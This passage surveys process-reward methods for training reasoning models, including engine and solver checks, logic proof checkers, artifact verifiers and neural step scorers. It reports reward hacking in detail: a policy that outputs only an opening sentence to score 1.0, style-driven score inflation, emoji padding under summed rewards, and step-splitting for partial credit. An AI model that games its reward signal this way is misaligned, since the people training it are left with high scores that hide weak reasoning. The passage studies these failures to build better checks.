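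In the run that Kim and colleagues plot, the weight for recognising checks fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 updates, while the weight for predicting continuations rose to 0.24. (With seven subtasks and T fixed at 1, no weight can fall below 0.058, so this run presumably used their variant that lowers T when performance is uneven.) The continuation score stayed below 0.05 throughout training despite having the largest weight, so extra weight does not guarantee learning. Adaptive weights helped more when the model started with more chess knowledge. In a model fine-tuned on a million positions, they reduced the average win-rate error to 18.7 points, from 22.0 with fixed weights.

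The main experiment compares three stages of training for two 8-billion-parameter models. The test positions have 27 legal moves on average, and a move counts as accurate only if it is the best one.

| Model and training | Move accuracy | Consistency | Capture accuracy | Win-rate error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuned only | 0.212 | 0.961 | 0.399 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3, then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.215 | 45.2 |
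| Qwen3, then outcome and step rewards | 0.536 | 0.978 | 0.615 | 21.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, fine-tuned only | 0.215 | 0.978 | 0.463 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 73.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then outcome and step rewards | 0.545 | 0.985 | 0.523 | 28.6 |

Outcome-only training raised move accuracy from about 0.21 to 0.54, but consistency with the model's own analysis fell to 0.721 and 0.312. Adding the step checks raised consistency to 0.978 and 0.985 with almost no change in accuracy. This is the clearest evidence so far that rewarding only the answer can make the reasoning trace worse while improving the answer.

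The kind of damage is less clear, because many of the larger models' apparent contradictions may be omitted win rates. The preprint treats the 0.312 as a sign that nearly 70% of the model's moves contradict its own analysis. However, the evaluation counts an omitted win rate as an error of 100 points, and a model that omits its win rates cannot be consistent with them. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, evidently stopped writing win rates after outcome-only training. Its win-rate error was 100 points and its consistency was zero, yet it still analysed 2.75 moves per position, and its continuations matched the engine's slightly more often than before. The outcome reward does not depend on win rates, so a model loses no reward by omitting them. At least one part of the trace improved under the outcome reward alone, with Qwen3-8B's accuracy in recognising checks rising from 0.651 to 0.936.

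A test of the same method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and checked whether each equation was true and whether the answer matched the trace's conclusion. The share of correct equations was 0.638 after fine-tuning, 0.658 after outcome-only training and 0.905 after training with step checks. Answer accuracy was about the same with step checks (0.763) as with outcome-only training (0.760). Outcome-only training reduced the agreement between trace and answer from 0.821 to 0.621, while step checks raised it to 0.889. In a version of the model without prior reasoning training, the outcome reward lowered both the share of correct equations and the agreement.

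A policy could satisfy the consistency check by choosing a move first and then giving it the highest win rate. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, Kim and colleagues altered the win rates in the traces so that a different move had the highest one. The final move changed in 93.6% of positions for the model trained with step checks and 41.5% for the outcome-only model. The step-checked model's answer therefore usually follows from the written win rates. The test does not show that those win rates come from studying the position, because the consistency reward trains the policy to name whichever move has the highest one. The win rates have average errors of 22 and 29 points, even after allowing for omissions, so many are probably too inaccurate to earn any reward.

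### Actions that match a solver's choice

An engine can also check actions instead of claims. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to play three puzzle games and checked their play with a program that can solve each game. A step is one action in the game, not a line of the trace. At each state, the solver lists the actions it rates as equally good. An action on the list earns +1, any other legal action normally earns 0, and an illegal or unreadable one earns −1.

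The lists depend on the game:

- In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. The solver searches for the shortest solutions and lists every first move that begins one.
- In Sudoku, the solver knows the completed grid. It lists the correct digits for cells that have only one possible digit or, if there are none, for the cells with the fewest possibilities. Other correct digits earn 0 and wrong ones −1.
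- In Minesweeper, the solver sees only what the player sees. It considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and lists the moves that are certain to be right. If there are none, it lists the guesses with the lowest risk.

The Minesweeper reward has an advantage over an outcome reward, since a sensible guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine.

During training, the policy writes four responses at each state. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, rescales the results across the batch, and updates the policy on all four responses. It then executes one of the highest-scoring actions and repeats the process from the new state.

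| Success rate (%) | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Solver-based reward | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The solver itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

These gains are large, but the comparison is not entirely even. Yuan and colleagues matched the number of responses the two methods produced at the first move of a game, but not the total computation. Part of the gain comes from continuing each game with the best of four actions, which exposes the policy to more promising states. On Sokoban, a simpler version that used the solver's scores without the four-way comparison reached 22.6%.

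The reward depends only on the action, so a response can agree with the solver and be rewarded even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a Sudoku grid. The first fills a forced cell for a valid reason. The second makes the same move but justifies it with a false statement about the row. The third correctly deduces a digit in a harder cell that is not on the solver's list, and the fourth enters a wrong digit. The rewards are +1, +1, 0 and −1. Subtracting their average of 0.25 gives relative scores of +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25 before rescaling. Training therefore reinforces the false justification as strongly as the valid one and makes the sound deduction in the harder cell less likely.

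The list also does not distinguish among the actions it leaves out. In Sokoban, a harmless detour earns 0, and so does pushing a box into a corner where it is permanently stuck.

Yuan and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting where the reward is only 1 or 0, the first update has the same direction as training the policy to imitate those of its own actions that the solver would choose. Direct imitation of the solver is therefore an obvious alternative, but they did not test it. They did test transfer to other tasks. After training on mathematics and the three games, the model averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks with solver-based rewards for the games and 51.3% with outcome rewards. This hints that the policy learned more than the solvers' preferences, but such a small difference between single training runs is weak evidence.

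### Conclusions admitted to a proof

In formal logic, a checker can examine the inference itself. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles that gives each premise in English and as a formula. Each model first writes its reasoning in free text, then writes a list of steps. Each step has an identifier, a conclusion written as a formula, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and the name of one inference rule.

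The checker goes through the list in order and applies four tests:

1. **Form.** The program can read the step, and all its fields are in place.
2. **Meaning.** The conclusion follows from the statements the step cites. A logic solver takes those statements together with the negation of the conclusion and looks for a situation in which all of them are true. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows.
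3. **Rule.** The inference is an instance of the rule the step names.
4. **Progress.** The conclusion is not a repetition, a restatement of something cited, or a statement that is true in every situation.

A step scores 0 if it fails the form test, 0.1 if it passes form but fails meaning, 0.3 if it passes both but fails rule or progress, and 1 if it passes every test.

The checker also lets later steps cite only the original premises and admitted conclusions. It keeps two lists of admitted conclusions, one for steps that pass the form and meaning tests, and a stricter one for steps that also pass the rule test.

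Consider a puzzle with four premises:

1. If the pump is running, the tank is filling.
2. The pump is not running.
3. If the tank is not filling, the alarm sounds.
4. If the alarm sounds, somebody calls the operator.

The policy writes the three lines below. The last column shows what the same lines would score if the first premise were "If the tank is filling, the pump is running".

| Line | Cites | Conclusion | Named rule | Score | Score with changed premise |
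|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Premises 1, 2 | The tank is not filling | Modus tollens | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | Line A, premise 3 | The alarm sounds | Implication elimination | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | Line B, premise 4 | Somebody calls the operator | Implication elimination | 0.1 | 1 |

Line A fails because the tank might be filling from another source. The solver finds a case, consistent with both cited premises, in which the pump is off and the tank is filling. The inferences in lines B and C are valid, but B fails because it cites A, which is not on the list, and C fails because it cites B. With the changed premise, A follows and the checker admits all three lines.

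A wrong rule name has a milder effect. If A followed from its premises but named the wrong rule, its conclusion would go only on the looser list. B could then pass the test of meaning but not the rule test, so both lines would score 0.3.

To assign credit, Zhang and colleagues give each step its own advantage. Apart from some smaller adjustments, it is

Aₜ = 3(Rₜ − b) + mₜÂ.

Rₜ is the step's score, and b is the recent average score of steps that name the same rule, limited to the range 0.3 to 0.7. Â is the usual group-relative advantage for the final answer. mₜ is 1 if the chain of citations behind the answer includes the step, and 0 otherwise.

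In a trace with a correct answer, Â = 1 and b = 0.5, a step that passes every test gets +2.5 if the answer depends on it and +1.5 if it does not. A step that fails the test of meaning gets −0.2 or −1.2 in the same two cases. The wrong step therefore becomes less likely even though the answer was right, whereas in the VPRM example a wrong label in a lucky trace received the same positive advantage as a correct one. This protection can fail because the chain follows the citations as written, including citations of rejected steps. If b is 0.3, a rejected step that the answer cites gets −0.6 + 1 = +0.4.

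After training, 41.2% of the steps written by Qwen2.5-7B passed the rule test, compared with 18.9% for the untrained model and 30.4% for the best competing method. Its answer accuracy was 3.2 points above the best competitor's. On the hardest problems, only 19.4% of its steps passed. The stronger Qwen3-8B answered about 96% of all problems correctly under most methods, which left little room to improve accuracy, but 94.4% of its steps passed, compared with 89.3% for the best competitor.

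Both sources of credit mattered for Qwen2.5-7B on the hard problems. Its accuracy was 44.9% with the full method, 37.9% without the step scores, and 41.4% when every step shared in the credit for the answer.

The pass rates come from the same checker that supplied the reward, so they measure the proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues rechecked finished outputs with two other logic solvers and with Isabelle, a proof assistant, and got identical pass rates, so a solver error is unlikely to explain the gains. There is also some evidence from outside the training data. On 51 problems from the human-written benchmark FOLIO, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that passed the rule test rose from 38.9% to 59.7%. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%, or three more correct answers out of 153.

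The checker cannot test whether ProverQA's formulas translate the English sentences correctly. If a formula misstates its sentence, the policy can earn full reward for proving the wrong thing. The guarantee also assumes that the premises are consistent, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The checker does not read the free text before the list of steps, so that text can contain anything.

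### Small checks on the record of a run

Few tasks come with their premises already in logical form. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (November 2026), settle for less. They search the record of an agent's run for artifacts, which are explicit items that a fixed rule can test, and ignore the reasoning around them. The rules differ by domain:

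| Task | Artifact | What the rule tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents | A citation with a passage, a sentence and a target phrase | The sentence is in the passage, and the phrase matches the agent's search or answer |
| Programming | A version of the code with a record of its test run | Running the tests again gives the recorded results |
| Questions about images | The coordinates of a cropped region and a stated answer | The crop matches the original image, and the stated answer matches the submitted one |
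| Mathematics | An equation between numbers | The arithmetic is right |

Each artifact receives a score between 0 and 1. The checker multiplies the scores by weights that sum to at most 1 and credits the result to the step that produced the artifact. The reward for step t is then

rₜ = w × (score of the final answer, at the last step only) + (1 − w) × (artifact scores of step t).

The training algorithm receives only these numbers, so developers can replace the checker without changing anything else, which is what "plug-and-play" means. Training uses only the final answer for the first 50 updates, then draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each prompt and applies it to all the responses in the group.

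The process reward is zero if the checker finds no artifacts, so an agent has to produce something checkable to earn any process reward. With only a penalty for false claims, making no claims would be the safest choice.

With Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy averaged 48.0% across five benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for training on outcomes alone. The most reliable gain is on HotpotQA, which has 7,405 test questions that require information from several documents. Accuracy there rose from 57.7% to 60.2%, or about 180 more correct answers. The largest gain, from 33.3% to 40.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition, is a difference of two problems out of 30. Xu and colleagues report no error bars, but a larger model also improved on all five benchmarks. The same checker also raised HotpotQA accuracy by 2.5 points under PPO, GRPO's predecessor.

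Artifact scores did not work as a substitute for checking the answer. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues rewarded the agent only for finding the sentences human annotators had marked as relevant. Accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. Combining this reward with the outcome reward gave 61.4%.

As in the crate problem, an equation can be true but irrelevant. A set of true equations can also be incomplete, as an example from the preprint's appendix illustrates. The problem concerns sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, increase by a fixed amount and include both 24 and 34. It asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all such sequences. The fixed amount must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10. A correct trace contains these equations:

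- 24 − 4 = 20 and 34 − 4 = 30
- 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18
- 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178

If the agent overlooks 5, it writes 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 and 4 × 3 + 9 × 13 = 129. Both equations are true, so every arithmetic check passes and the process reward is as high as before, but the answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues note that the check does not test whether the list of possibilities is complete. The citation check has a similar gap, because it confirms that a sentence exists but not that it answers the question.

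### Readable claims and a better reference

All four methods need claims or actions that a program can extract, and models do not always supply them. When Kim and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chess without first teaching it the required format, every output broke the format and accuracy stayed at zero. Zhang and colleagues found no readable list of steps in 285 of the 6,129 responses they examined. Text outside the required format, such as the free text before a proof or the justification for a Sudoku move, is not checked and has no direct effect on the process reward.

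The methods also need a reference that takes less compute or is more reliable than the policy. Compute is rarely the obstacle. Chess checks using precomputed engine analyses lengthened a training step from about 610 to 630 seconds. The Sokoban solver takes a tenth of a second per move, and the Sudoku solver takes less than a ten-thousandth.

Reliable references are harder to get outside games and logic. For simulated customer service, where no solver exists, Yuan and colleagues compared the policy's actions with those of a stronger language model. They gave the stronger model each task's reference solution and details hidden from the policy, and trained the policy only on tasks that the stronger model had solved in all four attempts. On airline tasks held out from training, the policy succeeded in 46.4% of attempts, compared with 34.8% after outcome-only training.

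Yuan and colleagues also deliberately degraded a good reference in Sokoban by swapping the +1 and 0 rewards on a random share of the legal actions. Success fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with a fifth of the rewards swapped and to 16.8% with two fifths swapped, which left the policy only slightly better than one trained on outcomes alone.

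## Neural step scorers and what training does to them

Where no solver or rulebook covers the reasoning, developers usually train a network to score the steps. Unlike a rule checker, the network can score any text. But that includes text that doesn't resemble its training data, and a policy keeps producing new kinds of text as it trains.

### How a network learns to score steps

A typical neural step scorer begins as an ordinary language model. Its developers put a marker after each step and train the model to follow the marker with a plus sign if the step is good and a minus sign if it is bad. The score rᵢ of step i is the probability of a plus when the model has to choose between the two signs. With a label yᵢ of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises

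L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

A good step that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30.

The labels can come from human annotators, an estimate of the chance of success, or another language model's verdict. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the success estimate, both based on continuations sampled from the step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does. If one continuation in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

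On a difficult problem, most continuations fail whichever step they start from, so a sound early step can get a label of 0. In one example, an exam question describes a woman with double vision and an overactive thyroid. The first two steps of the trace correctly connect her symptoms to thyroid disease, and a medical expert accepted both, but their success estimates were no higher than 0.125. Using a language model to judge each step avoids this problem, because the judge can accept a sound step even if the trace reaches a wrong answer. However, a scorer trained on those judgments also learns the judge's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues point out.

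The meaning of the labels also affects how developers score a whole trace. If each score estimates the chance of success, they use the last one, because it already takes account of everything before it. If each score estimates whether a step is correct, they use the lowest, because a single wrong step makes the trace invalid.

The loss measures only agreement with the labels, so a network can reduce it by using any feature that correlates with good labels, whether or not that feature makes a step right. Suppose annotators label 1,000 steps, of which 600 are tidy, meaning that they open with "therefore" and end in a neat equation. Of the tidy steps, 540 are correct, compared with 160 of the 400 untidy ones. A network that responds only to tidiness can score the two kinds 0.9 and 0.4. Its average score is then 0.7, which matches the share of correct steps, and it classifies 78% of the steps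 correctly without checking any mathematics. A policy trained against this network can raise its average score from 0.7 to 0.9 by writing tidily, even if its steps are correct no more often than before.

Real scorers pick up superficial features like tidiness, though they respond to other features too. Liu and colleagues describe a training method that adds a length penalty because step scorers commonly have a length bias. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

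### Med-PRM: guideline text for a learned judge

Med-PRM falls between a neural scorer and a rule checker because it receives passages from clinical guidelines and medical literature along with each trace. A large language model produced the training labels by reading a question, its correct answer, the retrieved passages and a trace, then marking each step as right or wrong. Yun and colleagues then trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to predict these labels. It receives the same passages but not the correct answer.

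To check the labels, medical experts annotated 180 steps from six questions. On the three easier questions, the large model's labels correlated at 0.74 with the experts' marks, not far above the success estimates (0.64 for soft labels and 0.70 for hard ones). On the three harder questions, the large model's correlation was 0.71, while the success estimates fell to 0.34 for soft labels and 0.31 for hard ones. Six questions is a small sample, but the drop is what we would expect if success estimates undervalue sound steps on hard problems.

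The retrieved passages also helped the trained scorer choose among 64 finished answers, although even without them it had most of its advantage over scorers trained on success estimates. With the passages, picking the highest-scoring trace gave 77.0% accuracy on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 74.9% for a majority vote.

A programmer who codes a guideline as a rule interprets it once, so any two traces with the same labels get the same score. Med-PRM, a learned judge, interprets the retrieved passages afresh for every step. Its score may not agree with them, and two wordings of the same step can score differently, but it can judge free text without a fixed vocabulary or decision tree. VPRMs also rely on a language model, which wrote their reference labels, but those labels were fixed before training began, so nothing the policy writes can change them. Med-PRM's search query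 includes the text of a trace, so a policy could in principle influence the evidence the judge receives.

Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM to select answers and filter fine-tuning examples, but largely did not explore reinforcement learning. Pronesti and colleagues later trained a policy using rewards from Med-PRM, and it performed worse than one trained with outcome rewards alone.

An outside test suggests one possible reason. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, took 6,500 medical questions, paired a correct trace for each with a deliberately corrupted one, and had 86 physicians review the material. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps. However, its overall score, which also counts performance on correct steps, was only 56.1%. About a third of the steps in the corrupted traces are wrong, so these two figures imply that it rejected more than half of the correct steps as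 well. (The task supplies a question and a trace, whereas Med-PRM learned to use retrieved passages too, so the test may understate its ability.)

Zheng and colleagues also trained a scorer on their own data. It caught 97.5% of the steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. A wrong number appears in the text, while detecting an omission requires comparing the trace with what it should have contained.

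### DeepSeek's verdict

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a neural scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

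The discussion gives no measurements, and DeepSeek's researchers say that their failure doesn't prove the approach unworkable. They found that step scorers were good at reranking finished answers and could help guide a search, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, the scorers' benefit didn't justify the added computation. The team used neural scorers for general qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

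The first two objections are weaker in domains where rule checkers work, because the rules there define the steps and determine whether each one is correct.

DeepSeek has since ended its policy of keeping neural scorers out of reasoning tasks and returned to using them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) describes a language model trained to verify mathematical proofs, whose verdicts help train the model that writes them. Training alternates between the two tasks. The verifier assesses each proof as a whole rather than scoring its steps, and a second check, called meta-verification, reduces the number of objections that the verifier makes up. As the proofs become harder to check, the team uses more compute for verification to label them automatically, then improves the verifier with those labels. DeepSeek thus accepted the need for retraining, which it had earlier counted against process reward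 models.

### Step scorers on edited traces

*DeepSeek-R1* did not describe how policies had exploited its step scorers, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in detail in *Reward Under Attack*. They tested open step scorers for mathematics, first on fixed traces and then as the only reward in training. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole trace. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

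For the fixed traces, they used GPT-4o to edit solutions from an existing benchmark in eight ways and measured how much each edit changed the reward. The first four edits in the table don't change the reasoning. The last four break the link between question and trace or add something false, so the reward should fall sharply.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen scorer | Average change, Skywork scorer (7B) |
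|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers pass the first half of the test, with averages that barely change. In the second half, a solution to a different problem often keeps much of its reward. The preprint is inconsistent about which scorer is worse at this. According to the text, the Skywork scorer reliably penalises mismatched questions, with changes clustered around −0.8, and the Qwen scorer mostly misses them, but by the averages in the table, the Skywork scorer is worse.

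Invented assumptions lowered the Skywork scorer's reward only slightly. The Qwen scorer's reward fell by an average of 0.78, and it tended to fall sharply or not at all. If it had always fallen by exactly 1 or 0, 22% of the corrupted traces would have received no penalty. The Skywork result is partly explained by the fact that the scorer estimates success. In one example, the edit inserts the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues. If the trace still reaches the right answer, the estimate need not fall much.

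These scorers evidently compare the trace with the question to some extent, but not dependably. In Tiwari and colleagues' table, the rewards fall by 0.85 and 0.45 when the numbers in the question are changed, even though the trace, and therefore its fluency, stays the same. Their conclusion that the scorers detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning therefore goes too far. Their preprint also reports that certain strings of tokens greatly raised the smaller Skywork scorer's rewards for flawed solutions but affected the two larger scorers much less.

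### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompts were problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. The step scorer supplied the whole reward, and they tracked the accuracy of the final answers separately.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4%. The scorer is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so by the end it rated solutions as more than 80% likely to succeed, on average, when fewer than 5% did.

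To find out what had earned the extra reward, they rephrased the trained policy's traces on problems from the 2025 AIME, keeping the mathematics the same. If the gain came from the mathematical content, rephrasing should leave it alone. The average rewards were:

- 0.246 for the policy before training,
- 0.641 for the policy after training,
- 0.472 for the trained policy's traces after rephrasing.

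Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style.

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, since accuracy had hardly moved and the paper describes the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed. Some of the remainder may also come from stylistic features that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps. A useful control would be to rephrase the untrained policy's traces as well, to see how much rewording alone lowers the reward.

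The 43% is surprising because rephrasing barely lowered scores in the earlier test. The results may differ because the fixed traces were ordinary solutions, whereas many training updates had moved the policy towards whatever wording scored best. If so, a scorer can seem insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward style heavily once a policy has trained against it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the earlier test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and the training run used the smaller one.

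The run with the Qwen scorer failed in a simpler way. Its reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and output only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This sentence contains no error, so a scorer that looks for errors does not penalise it. Scoring a trace by its lowest step removes the incentive to add easy steps, but it also means that a further step can never raise the reward. Suppose a group contains three real attempts, whose weakest steps score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one response that stops after the opening sentence and scores 1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70. GRPO makes all three attempts less likely, including the best one. Once every response in the group is the same sentence, all the advantages are 0 and the reward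 no longer changes the policy.

### How far the result reaches

The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the scorers than it may seem. A model of this size rarely solves an AIME problem, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and even a perfect scorer might not have helped much. In early runs by DeepSeek's researchers, a general model with 7 billion parameters also made no meaningful progress on AIME problems, though a model of the same size specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on the 2024 problems after long training. The reward is stronger evidence against the scorers, because a sound scorer would have kept it low while the answers were wrong.

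Two training runs, each with a different scorer, are also too few to show how often either failure occurs. A larger policy trained on easier problems would produce more correct solutions, and a scorer could then reinforce real progress before the policy learned to exploit the scorer.

Neither run included an outcome reward, which many developers would add. An outcome reward would give nothing to the empty opening sentence, but it can affect the advantages only in groups with at least one right answer. With a 4% chance of success per response and the groups of 16 that *DeepSeek-R1* used, 52% of groups (0.96¹⁶) would contain no right answer, and the step scorer alone would determine the advantages in those groups. The actual share would probably be higher, because a weak policy's few successes tend to fall on the same few problems.

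### Which of these failures a rule checker prevents

A rule checker removes the sensitivity to style that the rephrasing test measured, at least for the items it checks. If a chess trace claims a win rate of 77%, the score for that claim depends on the number and the engine's estimate, regardless of how the surrounding sentences are written. In Zhang and colleagues' logic checker, two formulas with the same meaning get the same result on the test of meaning. Wording affects the score only if it stops the program from finding the claim.

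Using rules alone does not stop a policy from earning credit only for avoiding errors. The equation checker in the crate example has the same weakness as the Qwen scorer, since it gives full marks to a single true but irrelevant equation.

The remedy is to require particular content. The VPRM checker requires a label for every named step, and the chess checker gives 0 for each missing claim, so an empty trace earns nothing from either. The artifact checker of Xu and colleagues requires less, since in mathematics any true equation satisfies it.

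## Adding up step scores, and the shortcuts each way of adding invites

Accurate step scores can still produce a bad reward. Training has to combine them into credit for the whole trace or for its parts, and every common way of doing so lets the policy score higher without reasoning better.

### Five ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a trace has four steps, which a checker scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and each score is exactly the probability that the step is correct. The third step is hard, but the solution requires it. The table compares this trace with three others that the policy could write.

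| Trace | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attempt: 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Full attempt plus four trivial steps at 0.95 | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Hard step left out: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| First step only: 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The full attempt does not come first in any column.

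Adding up step scores rewards longer attempts as long as the typical step scores above zero. If the designers subtract 1 from every score, making them all negative, it rewards shorter attempts instead. The full attempt then totals −1.2, the padded one −1.4 and the single step −0.1.

An average of step scores does not grow with length, but easy steps dilute the effect of a weak step. For example, adding four trivial remarks can raise an average from 0.70 to 0.83 without changing the argument. Leaving out the hard step raises it nearly as much.

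When a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding trivial steps doesn't raise it. But each added step is another chance of a low score, so the policy scores better by writing fewer steps and claiming less. If each honest step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a 20-step trace has a 64% chance of containing at least one.

A product has the same weakness and also penalises length directly, since ten steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60 and two give 0.90. *Grounding the Score* (2026) corrects for length when choosing among finished answers by using a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. This brings back dilution, so the four trivial steps in the example raise the geometric mean from 0.67 to 0.80.

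If the last step's score measures whether that step is correct, a policy can raise its reward by ending with a safe remark. If the score estimates the chance of eventual success, such a remark should not change it. But that estimate assumes the trace will continue, so a policy can score well by writing a promising opening and stopping there.

These differences matter less when a scorer only chooses among finished answers, because the model that wrote them has not adapted to the scorer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) picked one of eight answers using either the last step's score or the product of all step scores, and the two methods' average results differed by a point or less for each of three models. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that averaging the step scores worked slightly better than taking the minimum.

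### Long traces under summation

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added the summed scores of a neural step scorer to a reward for correct answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 24.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with only the correct-answer reward raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores included, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

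In one trace from this run, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and later steps that consisted of one word or an emoji. The later steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still raised the total because the step scores were summed. The total came to 146, while a right answer was worth 5.

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and then sets anything above zero to zero, so good steps get zero and bad steps get a negative score. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score and drops the score of the last step. The total credit from a step onward is then that step's own score plus the reward for the answer. An easy step can still get more credit than a hard one in the same position, but extra steps no longer add to the credit of earlier ones. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip,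 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% from rewarding answers alone, so the fixes prevented the damage but barely improved accuracy.

Dividing by length did not reliably fix the problem. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the last sentence of a correct solution enough times raised its length-normalised reward above the original's. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on a mixture of the average step score and the final-answer reward. On eight mathematics benchmarks, all three scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with the final-answer reward alone.

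Liu and colleagues use the step scorer only to find the first error in a wrong answer, and give partial credit to the text before it. The policy marks its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to get more credit by splitting its work into more steps. Suppose a 100-word step goes wrong near the end. As a single step, it earns no partial credit. If the policy splits the same words into ten short steps, the first nine can be correct and earn credit. To stop this, Liu and colleagues withheld credit from the last stretch of text before the error. The number of steps fell, and the method then beat outcome-only training by 1.4 to 1.9 points. They acknowledge that it still depends on step markers that the policy controls.

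### PURE: credit from the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is the most detailed study of combination rules in training. It attributes much of the reward hacking seen with neural step scorers to summation, and its method, PURE, replaces the sum of step scores with their minimum.

In reinforcement learning, the return of a step is the reward from that step onwards, and it determines how much credit the step receives. The usual return is a sum. In PURE, if w is the worst-scoring step of a trace with n steps, the return of step t is

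Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. The steps after it get neither credit nor blame. For a trace whose third step is wrong, the two rules give:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Summed return | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Min-form return | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the wrong step a positive return because the good step after it outweighs the error. The opening step has the highest return, partly because the most steps follow it. In practice, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, but this does not remove the advantage of having many good scores later.

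PURE needs no new training algorithm. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores,

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

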